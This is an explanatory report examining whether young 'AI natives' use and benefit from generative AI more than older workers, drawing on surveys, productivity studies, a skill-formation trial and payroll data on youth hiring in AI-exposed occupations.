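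A more plausible reason to hire young people, according to the Miami Herald, is that they are "unburdened by legacy workflows". This restates the theory of vintage-specific human capital, and it applies equally to a 45-year-old who has just changed careers. Daniel Shapero, LinkedIn's chief executive, thinks employers may also assume that young people know more about AI even if they don't (Royle, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO warns the job market is ‘frozen’*). Start-ups built around AI seem less convinced, since they do 15% less entry-level hiring than their peers (Stan, 2026, *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*).

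### Young people use AI more, but not at work

The largest official survey of AI use comes from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, which first asked about generative AI in 2025. National statistical institutes asked around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 whether they had used it in the past three months to create content such as text, images or code (Our World in Data, 2026). The share who had fell steadily with age, from 64% of those aged 16 to 24 to 7% of those aged 65 to 74 (Eurostat, *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*). *Cyprus youth among top AI users as generative tools surge in 2025* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) gives the figures by purpose.

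| Used generative AI in the EU, 2025 | Ages 16 to 24 | Ages 16 to 74 |
|---|---|---|
| For any purpose | 63.8% | 32.7% |
| For private purposes | 44.2% | 25.1% |
| For formal education | 39.3% | 9.4% |

Young people were about four times as likely to use AI for education, as expected, since many of them were still studying. Use for work was similar in the two groups. Among people aged 25 to 64, about a fifth used AI for work, according to the European Data Portal. These comparisons include people without jobs, so they can't show whether young workers use AI more than older ones.

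An American survey avoids this problem by counting work use only among people with jobs. The table comes from Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults.

| American adults | 18 to 29 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use AI chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
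| Use them for work (employed people only) | 41% | 43% | 29% | 18% |
| Use them for emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |

People in their thirties and forties use chatbots at work about as often as people under 30. Among those who use chatbots at all, about 56% of people aged 30 to 49 do so every day, compared with 47% of people under 30. Emotional support is one of the few purposes for which adults under 30 clearly use chatbots more.

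The age gap in overall use has also changed quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the share of adults in each age group who have used ChatGPT.

| Year | 18 to 29 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Adults under 30 led the 30-to-49 group by 12 points in 2023 and 17 points in 2025, but by only 6 points in 2026. Pew changed the wording of the question in 2026, which may explain part of the drop.

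In 2025, use of generative AI fell by 15 to 17 points from each age group to the next, with no unusual drop at the digital native cutoff. In 2026, use dropped sharply between people aged 30 to 49, most of whom were born after 1980, and people over 50, who were born before then. A supporter of the digital native thesis could cite this drop, but a lifelong difference in fluency would not appear from one year to the next. Use in 2026 also fell by 18 points between the two oldest groups, neither of which contains any digital natives.

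In 1989, American workers under 25 used computers at work less than those aged 40 to 54, partly because employers chose who got one. Anyone with a phone can now try a chatbot for free, so young people haven't had to wait for an employer to supply one. But at work, where employers still influence which tools people use, the youngest workers have no lead in using generative AI.

### Comparing people in the same occupation

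Young workers use AI at work about as much as older workers overall, but they could still lead within each occupation. In an invented example, 60% of workers in their forties have desk jobs, but only 40% of workers in their twenties do. Among desk workers, 70% of the young and 60% of the older group use AI, while in other jobs 22% of the young and 18% of the older group do. The totals are then 41% for the young and 43% for the older group, which match Pew's totals even though young people lead in both kinds of job.

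The best evidence from within a single occupation is about programmers, and it measures experience instead of age. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, came from AI. The researchers collected Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the human versions from the AI ones and ran it on about 5 million functions from 2019 to 2024.

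By the end of 2024, American developers were using AI to write about 29% of their new Python functions. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, while the most experienced used it for 27%. Daniotti and colleagues note that earlier surveys of workers also found that people early in their careers used AI more.

So a gap of 10 percentage points remains in this occupation. It may not be an age gap, because a 45-year-old who has just taken up programming counts as a newcomer and a 28-year-old who joined GitHub as a teenager counts as a veteran. It may also have changed since, given how quickly Americans in their thirties and forties caught up in 2026. It is unclear how much of the age gap remains in other occupations, but Eurostat's finding that education strongly predicts AI use gives reason to expect that some of it would disappear.

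### Who gains more from AI at work

People who use a tool more do not necessarily work better with it. Most studies of who works better with generative AI compare people by experience, and their results conflict. The studies also tested different tools, most of which are several generations old.

| Workers | AI tool | Average gain | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support agents | Assistant built on an early GPT model | 15% more problems resolved | Less experienced agents |
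| Programmers building a web server | GitHub Copilot, based on OpenAI's Codex | 55.8% less time | Less experienced and older programmers |
| Programmers at large companies | AI code completion | About a quarter more output | Less experienced programmers |
| American programmers on GitHub, to 2024 | Any, including Copilot and ChatGPT | 3.6% more contributions | Experienced programmers |
| Small business owners in Kenya | Advice from GPT-4 | Some did better, some worse | Owners who were already doing well |

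The best-known study, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), looked at customer support. A company gave its agents an assistant that suggested replies while they chatted with customers. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report that studies of consulting, legal questions and writing found the same pattern, with the largest gains among less experienced or less skilled people. They also describe the studies of company programmers and Kenyan business owners.

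These results seem to favour the young, who are usually less experienced. But *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), by Peng and colleagues, separated age from experience in the Copilot trial, which paid programmers to build a web server as quickly as possible. Those who gained most included less experienced programmers and, contrary to what the AI native label implies, older ones. The trial was small and tested only one task, though, and older programmers may have gained more only because they were slower without the tool.

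Daniotti and colleagues found the reverse pattern for experience. They compared each developer's output across quarters, so lasting differences between people would not affect the result. For an average developer, going from no AI to using it for 29% of functions was associated with 3.6% more commits (sets of changes saved to a project). The whole gain came from senior developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Early-career developers used AI more, but the effect on their commits was too small to distinguish from chance.

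Two of the researchers overstate this finding. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* quotes Daniotti as saying "Beginners hardly benefit at all", and in Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), Wachs says the gap between novices and experienced programmers is widening. Commits measure contributions to open-source projects, so a beginner who uses AI to finish a task in half the time and then stops working would show no gain. Developers may also turn to AI in quarters when they are busy anyway. The data are strong evidence that heavy use doesn't automatically make beginners more productive, but weaker evidence that they gain nothing.

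A natural experiment gave a similar result. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the work of 36,000 GitHub users before and after. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without it, while experienced ones were slightly slower on routine tasks. The ChatGPT of early 2023 made many more programming mistakes than today's models, so of the results in the field the table covers, this one is probably the least likely to hold now.

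### When AI replaces experience and when it needs it

The conflict is easier to understand if a worker's result depends on two things: how often the AI's draft is right, and how often the worker notices when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and the worker catches and fixes a share *c* of its mistakes, the share of tasks that end up right is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

In this invented example, a novice gets 50% of tasks right without AI, and an expert gets 90% right. When they use AI, the novice catches 20% of its mistakes and the expert catches 90%.

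| Share of AI drafts that are right | Novice's result | Expert's result |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 96% |
| 30% | 44% | 93% |

Novices gain far more than experts from an AI that is usually right, because it makes up for what they don't know. If the AI is usually wrong, novices do worse than they would alone because they follow its bad drafts, while experts still gain a little.

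Customer support is closer to the top of the table. Many customers have the same few problems, so a suggested reply is often right, and an agent in their second week can send the reply a good agent would write after a year. Work on an existing software project is further down, because the code must fit with thousands of lines that the AI may not have seen. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers gain more because they understand the AI's code and spot its mistakes more quickly. The Kenyan study resembles the bottom row, since the same advice helped strong businesses and harmed weak ones.

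"The GenAI Wall Effect", a study by researchers at Harvard and Stanford, found a similar limit when people used AI to do the work of another occupation. AI helped people with some relevant skill but not those who lacked enough expertise, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. It was also more useful for coming up with ideas than for carrying them out. People can easily discard a weak idea, but only someone who knows the field will notice the mistakes in a finished piece of work.

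The formula also suggests that if a new model gets 90% of a task right where the old one got 30%, novices go from losing to gaining more than anyone else. Better AI should therefore help inexperienced workers catch up on a fixed task, and the findings from 2023 and 2024 probably understate how much it can help them. But people tend to give better tools harder work. A programmer who used to ask for single functions may now ask for a whole program, where mistakes are harder to find. Experience would then stay valuable on the new tasks even as it lost its value on the old ones.

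None of this depends on age itself. A 50-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer could gain or lose for the same reasons as a 22-year-old, and may be better at noticing when a plausible answer makes no business sense.

### Whether juniors can teach their seniors

Companies often let younger staff teach older colleagues a new technology, and calling young people AI natives encourages companies to do the same with AI. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* describes how Kate Kellogg of MIT, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf of Warwick Business School and colleagues tested how good the advice would be. In July and August 2023, they interviewed 78 junior consultants with one or two years of experience, who had just used GPT-4 to advise a fictional clothing retailer in an experiment. The researchers asked them what problems AI might cause in their work with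 managers and how to solve them.

The juniors' suggestions differed from those of AI experts in three ways. They reflected a shallow understanding of what the technology could do, aimed to change people's habits instead of the system, and applied only at the project level. To deal with errors, for example, the juniors proposed training users to check the results, whereas experts would prefer a model that links to its sources. The juniors also thought managers should review their prompts and agree with them on when AI was reliable enough to use. Experts would have the company decide where it could tolerate errors.

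Warwick Business School's *No short cuts to success* concludes that junior staff are not a reliable source of expertise and that managers need proper training. The study supports its conclusion about juniors, but it didn't test managers, who might have given worse advice. Some of the juniors' ideas were also sensible for people in their position, since a second-year consultant can check an answer but can't choose which model the firm buys. GPT-4 was only a few months old when the study was done, so these consultants had little experience of it and were not AI natives. A similar study today would involve people who had used chatbots throughout their degrees.

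The juniors had a similar weakness to the eighth-graders in the ICILS test. They could operate the tool but were weaker at judging when to trust it. A manager could still learn from them how to start a conversation with a chatbot, but learning that might take only an afternoon.

### Whether relying on AI slows learning

If experience allows people to catch AI's mistakes, it matters whether they still gain it when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomized trial for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

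The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. A gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was slightly faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

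A pilot with 20 people helps to explain why the main study found no clear gain in speed. In the pilot, the AI group was clearly faster, and 90% of them finished both tasks, compared with 60% of those without AI. Recordings showed that people without AI lost time on basic Python details, such as how to format text. Shen and Tamkin added hints about these details to the main study, and most of the advantage disappeared. In the pilot, the assistant had mainly supplied basic knowledge that a few lines of instructions could also provide.

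The average does not show how much people differed in their use of the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
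| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Half of these people scored about 69% on average, as well as the group without AI, and the other half scored about 33%. This doesn't show that anyone can avoid the loss by asking for explanations, which is roughly the lesson Anthropic draws in its own summary, because the groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to these patterns. The curious or more able programmers may have asked better questions, and they would probably have scored well anyway.

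The trial can't show whether AI slows learning more for the young, because most participants were 25 to 35. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. People with AI scored lower at every level of experience, so years of programming did not obviously protect them. The trial was also short, and participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could, so they had less reason to understand Trio than someone who will work with it for the next two years.

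Other studies suggest that gains made with AI often disappear when people lose access to it. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which AI improved people's performance on writing tasks, but not on later tasks they did alone. Another study compared AI to an exoskeleton, because consultants without technical training could do data science with it but not once it was taken away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. The paper cautions that assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't show that AI caused students to learn less.

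Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, which carry out a task with little input, because composing a question is a way of thinking about the problem, but they did not test this. The loss may also matter less if an agent almost always gets Trio right, since a programmer may then need to know it no better than most drivers know their gearbox. The danger is that AI becomes good enough that people stop learning before it is good enough to go unchecked.

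Young workers are the most exposed to that danger because they have the most left to learn. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for more of their code than anyone else. Early adoption, which supporters of the AI native idea count as an advantage, could therefore leave some young workers less skilled at 30 than their elders were at that age, but no study has followed them long enough to tell. Some young people seem to share this worry. In Pew's survey, 25% of adults under 30 thought chatbots helped their creativity and 20% thought they hurt it, while older groups leaned more clearly towards saying they helped.

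### Who notices when AI is wrong

Researchers don't seem to have given young and older people the same AI answers, some of them wrong, and compared how many mistakes each group caught. This would be the most direct test of whether young people work better with AI. The two groups would need similar education and knowledge of the subject, because a 55-year-old nurse will catch medical errors that a 20-year-old misses, however much either of them knows about chatbots.

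Surveys of confidence are a poor substitute for measures of skill. In Pew's data, 31% of adults under 30 were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49, 12% of those aged 50 to 64 and 6% of those over 65. The gap is partly because fewer older people use chatbots. Among users, the shares are roughly 47%, 38%, 29% and 26%. The youngest users are still the most confident, although users in their thirties and forties are more likely to use chatbots every day. Eighth-graders were also confident about judging websites, but few could name one way to check whether a site was reliable.

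About 48% of Americans under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, a larger share than in any older group. But a person can distrust AI and still accept a wrong answer from it, particularly on an unfamiliar subject. In the Trio trial, the gap between people who learned with AI and people who learned without it was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

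## Jobs and pay of young and older workers as AI spreads

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, US employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen among people in their early twenties and grown among people in their late thirties and forties. Young people are doing worst in these jobs, where they should be doing best if growing up with technology decided who gains from it.

### What American payroll records show

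Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, analysed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American employees. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. Their main measure of an occupation's exposure to AI uses GPT-4's ratings of how easily a language model could take over each of its tasks. They ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into fifths.

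Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 workers in November 2022).

The first version of the paper, from August 2025, put the decline at 13%, and a November 2025 version put it at 16%. Both figures came from a different method, which adjusted for changes at individual firms. By the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four points over the following year.

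The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, using firms in the records since 2018.

| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed | The same, adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −17.9 points | −9.1 points |
| 26 to 30 | −4.8 points | −4.5 points |
| 31 to 34 | −1.4 points | −1.5 points |
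| 35 to 40 | +0.1 points | +1.3 points |
| 41 to 49 | +3.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points | −2.9 points |

Only the youngest group's figures are statistically significant, and the adjusted figure only barely is. The age gap also isn't where the digital native thesis predicts, because it separates the youngest digital natives from the rest, the oldest of whom are now 46. Across all occupations, employment grew fastest among people aged 35 to 40.

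So far, the digital native thesis has done badly as a forecast about careers. This doesn't mean that 23-year-olds are worse at using AI, because a bank that needs fewer junior analysts will hire fewer of them however good the applicants are.

### Young people lose openings, not jobs

The same records show no general loss of jobs to AI. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment can fall sharply among young workers without falling much overall. Suppose a company employs 100 people of every age from 22 to 64, and each year it hires 100 people aged 22 to replace those who retire. If it cuts hiring to 80 a year, after four years it has 320 workers aged 22 to 25 instead of 400, a fall of 20%, but nobody has lost a job and total employment has fallen by less than 2%.

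Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap in young workers' employment between exposed occupations and the least exposed ones came from hiring. Young workers' departures from exposed occupations fell at least as much as their departures from the least exposed ones.

A general hiring slump may explain part of the employment gap between young workers in jobs exposed to AI and those in other jobs. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, while a 23-year-old in a warehouse may have been there since 19. When all employers hire less, the number of young people in graduate jobs falls first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by looking at jobs that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar gap in both.

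In 2025, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, using résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. According to AI World, junior hiring at the adopters slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing. Graduates of mid-ranking universities fared worst. However, firms that were already planning to employ fewer juniors may be more likely to invest in AI.

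### Results from other countries

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, that hiring in France has followed a similar pattern. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Contract terminations have fallen too. Firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

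The press highlighted larger numbers. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) cites a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts are also ending, so this does not mean that 75,000 fewer young people are in work each year. Young French people also lost hiring opportunities for reasons unrelated to AI.

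CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a November study by Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, which found little sign that AI is the reason young people are finding it harder to get hired. According to Head Topics, another outlet that covered the study, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. In the American payroll data, by contrast, young people's employment in the less exposed occupations grew.

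Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Researchers studying the invented company above could correctly report a 20% fall in hiring, a 20% fall in the number of young workers over four years, or almost no change in total employment. The French finding of fewer hires but unchanged headcount therefore doesn't conflict with the American one.

The effect of AI on jobs and pay also depends on how deeply firms use it. Using a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, but mainly in support functions. These firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

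Estimates for the United States also depend heavily on the data used. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP records but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, and the survey figure is compatible with no gap. The ADP sample overrepresents larger firms and more exposed occupations. It also leaves out firms founded after 2021, where some young people may have found the jobs that big employers no longer offer. The true national gap is probably smaller than 19%, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that government administrative records show a similar pattern.

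### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The main rival explanations are interest rates, the end of a pandemic boom, remote work and education.

Higher interest rates seem to explain little of the gap. American rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and employers hire less when borrowing is expensive. But occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity narrowed the gap only from 17.9 points to 17.8. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, mainly in industries that make and sell goods. The timing is stronger evidence, since the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

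The pandemic further complicates the picture. Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 came afterwards, which a reversal of the boom alone should not have produced. Still, the relative decline had been under way for two years before ChatGPT, and whatever drove it then may have continued. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers date the fall in hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022, most of which preceded ChatGPT.

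Remote work could also hurt beginners, who learn partly by watching colleagues. According to Journal du Net's account of the French study, jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only from 17.9 points to about 15. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more.

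Education is the strongest challenge to the AI explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, so exposure to AI and the need for a degree are hard to separate. If a degree mainly certifies knowledge that AI can also supply, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect and the unadjusted gap is closer to the truth, but the adjusted gap is closer if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared.

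One result is hard to explain without AI. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its Claude models, and classifies the use as automation, in which Claude does the task, or augmentation, in which Claude helps a person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both measures.

| Age | Employment change where automation is one standard deviation higher | Where augmentation is one standard deviation higher |
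|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −9.8% | +1.6%, possibly due to chance |
| 26 to 30 | −3.6% | +1.0%, possibly due to chance |
| 41 to 49 | −0.8%, possibly due to chance | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6%, possibly due to chance | +1.5% |

Interest rates or remote work don't obviously explain why young people would be hurt only in occupations where Claude's users hand over whole tasks. The data cover only users of one company's models, and people may hand over whole tasks mostly in occupations that were already shrinking. But the split between occupations resembles the one Kogan and colleagues found for earlier technologies.

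AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the gap, perhaps a large part, but nobody has measured its share. Institut du Québec (2026) reached the same conclusion about young IT workers in Quebec, who have lost jobs since ChatGPT's release, though there is no proof that AI was responsible. Employers' explanations are unreliable because, according to DG Trésor, the French Treasury, some blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway.

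### Pay and the value of experience

The experience premium is the extra pay that experienced workers get over beginners with similar education. AI could raise or lower it. In the customer support study, a chat assistant helped newer agents most, which might lead employers to pay beginners closer to what experts earn. But if AI lets four juniors do the work of five, an employer may hire one fewer.

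So far, employers have changed how many young people they hire far more than what they pay them. In the ADP records, young recruits' starting pay shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Older recruits' starting pay has risen modestly faster in exposed jobs, which suggests a slightly higher premium for them. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs at every age. The records cover only base salary, not the bonuses and shares that make up much of the pay in exposed occupations such as software.

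A 2026 study by Peng, cited in Levy Yeyati's *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), found that the pay premium of Americans aged 31 to 50 over those under 30 had grown by 1.3% compared with the years before the pandemic. The gap in their unemployment rates had grown by about 0.6 percentage points. Both gaps grew mainly in occupations where AI can substitute for workers. These changes are small, and they also include the effects of everything else that has happened since before the pandemic.

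Employers rarely cut starting salaries quickly, so a fall in demand for beginners would probably reduce hiring first and affect pay later.

### What happens when AI does the beginners' work

Junior work produces something for the employer, but it also trains the worker. Economists at CREI, a research institute in Barcelona, have modelled what happens when a machine takes it over. In Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, people work for two periods and choose between two kinds of job. One kind pays the same throughout. The other has a career ladder, on which nobody can do senior work without having done junior work first. Output on the ladder is

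*S*^α × (*J* + *k*)^(1 − α)

where *S* is senior labour, *J* is junior labour, *k* is automated junior work, and α, which is above one half, is the weight of senior work. Automated work is a perfect substitute for a junior's. People differ in how good they are at ladder jobs, and they can borrow freely against future pay. Senior work is too expensive to automate.

Once automation is cheaper than a junior worker, junior pay falls to the cost of automation. Senior pay rises because cheaper junior work makes each senior more productive. In the invented example below, α is two-thirds, and a dollar earned in the second half of a career is worth 50 cents at the start.

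| Cost of automating junior work | Yearly pay as a junior | Yearly pay as a senior | Sum of the two | Value at the start of a career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to use | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% below junior pay | $27,000 | $63,200 | $90,200 | $58,600 |
| 80% below junior pay | $6,000 | $134,200 | $140,200 | $73,100 |

A worker could instead earn $40,000 a year throughout in a job without a ladder. At the start of a career, that job is also worth $60,000, so before automation the two careers are equally attractive. Automation that is only 10% cheaper lowers the value of the ladder, and the worker leaves it. Their yearly pay in the two halves of the career then adds up to $80,000 instead of $90,000. Pay equals output in this model, so the economy's output falls by the same amount. Mediocre automation can therefore make a country poorer in the long run, although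 very good automation makes it richer.

People who are already senior when automation arrives do best. They earned $30,000 as juniors and now earn $63,200. Everyone who becomes senior after them accepts lower pay when young, and Asriyan and colleagues show that all these later workers are worse off when the savings from automation are small. Output rises at first, because the economy still has its existing experienced workers, and falls only once they retire. Good early figures would therefore not rule out a later loss.

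Markets work perfectly in the model, so any policy that prevented the loss of skill would hurt someone, starting with today's senior workers. Other economists, including Garicano and Rayo, derive a similar loss by assuming that firms and trainees can't write contracts that fully reward training. In that case, policy could in principle help everyone.

The evidence behind the CREI model comes from industrial robots. American industries where robots took over mainly junior tasks lost more jobs, their workforces grew older, and pay rose more steeply with age. The savings from robots seem to have been large enough to raise total output, but by the model's estimate, so many people left the labour force that robots added hardly anything to GDP.

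The model fits AI less closely. In the model, young people turn away from the career ladder because junior pay falls, but in the payroll data pay has hardly moved and employers are offering fewer junior jobs. If salaries are slow to adjust, young people lose access to the ladder without choosing to leave it, which is worse for them. The model also assumes that people can learn to do senior work only by doing junior work. AI might offer other ways to learn, although in the Trio trial, programmers who could consult an AI assistant learned less than those who couldn't.

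The most important assumption is that AI remains unable to do senior work. If AI took over senior tasks instead, the result would reverse, with senior pay falling, junior pay rising, and more young people starting in junior jobs.

### What fast adoption costs older workers

The payroll data show no clear effect of AI on the employment of Americans over 50. But a worker of that age who loses a job faces worse prospects than a 23-year-old who fails to get one. Levy Yeyati cites research in which displaced workers over 55 were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to find new work than people in mid-career, and took about twice as long. Older workers also have less reason to retrain because they are close to retirement, and only about a third of people aged 60 to 65 take part in training, compared with more than half of those aged 25 to 44. A 1996 review of earlier studies found that older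 adults mastered training material less completely and needed more time, which is some evidence that age affects learning itself, apart from the incentive to learn.

Levy Yeyati builds these differences into a model of how fast a country should automate. In the model, workers who lose routine jobs wait for retraining, and each year some finish it while others give up work for good. Older workers finish at 60% of the rate of younger ones and are more likely to give up work. Workers of all ages are more likely to do so when jobs are lost faster than the system can retrain people.

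Suppose that 12% of displaced older workers retrain each year and 2% give up. Eventually 2 in 14, or 14%, leave work permanently. If automation speeds up and 7% give up each year, then 7 in 19, or 37%, leave. Suppose also that younger workers stay confident enough that none give up at either speed. The table shows the results for every 100 people displaced.

| Older workers among the 100 | Leave work for good, slow automation | Leave work for good, fast automation |
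|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 7 |
| 60 | 9 | 22 |

Faster adoption ends 4 or 5 more careers in the younger group and 13 more in the older one, so the best speed depends on the ages of the workers who lose their jobs. In Levy Yeyati's own calculation, the best rate of adoption is about 0.35 when three-quarters of displaced workers are young and about 0.24 when only 35% are. The exact figures are unreliable because the model's parameters are rough assumptions, including the disadvantage of older workers. The finding that adoption should be slower when more of the displaced workers are older is more reliable. It also follows that spending on retraining does more good in an ageing country, although such a country will have less money for it.

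The model fits the evidence on young workers better than it seems to. AI can affect young workers first, because it does the work employers give to beginners, even if most people who never return to work are old. Young people may not recover fully either, since Rothstein found lasting employment losses among graduates who entered a weak labour market.

### How this differs from computerization

In Kogan and colleagues' records, newcomers' earnings rose relative to those of similar incumbents when earlier technologies assisted workers. Newcomers had no outdated expertise to lose, and colleges and training schemes could teach them the skills employers now wanted.

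AI weakens the second of these advantages. Generative AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that schools and universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this codified knowledge, as opposed to the tacit knowledge people pick up through practice. They found that entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The first result disappears after adjusting for education but the second remains, so the evidence that experience helps is stronger than the evidence that book learning has lost value.

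Graduates may still drop old habits more easily than 50-year-olds, but they need jobs to use that advantage. Earlier, German factories that installed robots also kept their older workers and hired fewer young ones.

Kogan and colleagues tracked the pay of entrants who had already found a job, all of them over 25, while the payroll study mainly shows how few people in their early twenties get one. Both findings could hold for AI if fewer beginners enter exposed occupations but the ones who get in earn well. Starting pay in the ADP records shows no sign that new recruits are doing badly.

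The time span differs too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have three and a half years of data since ChatGPT. Employment hardly shifted towards computer-intensive occupations until about 2000, so data ending in 1984 would show almost none of the change.
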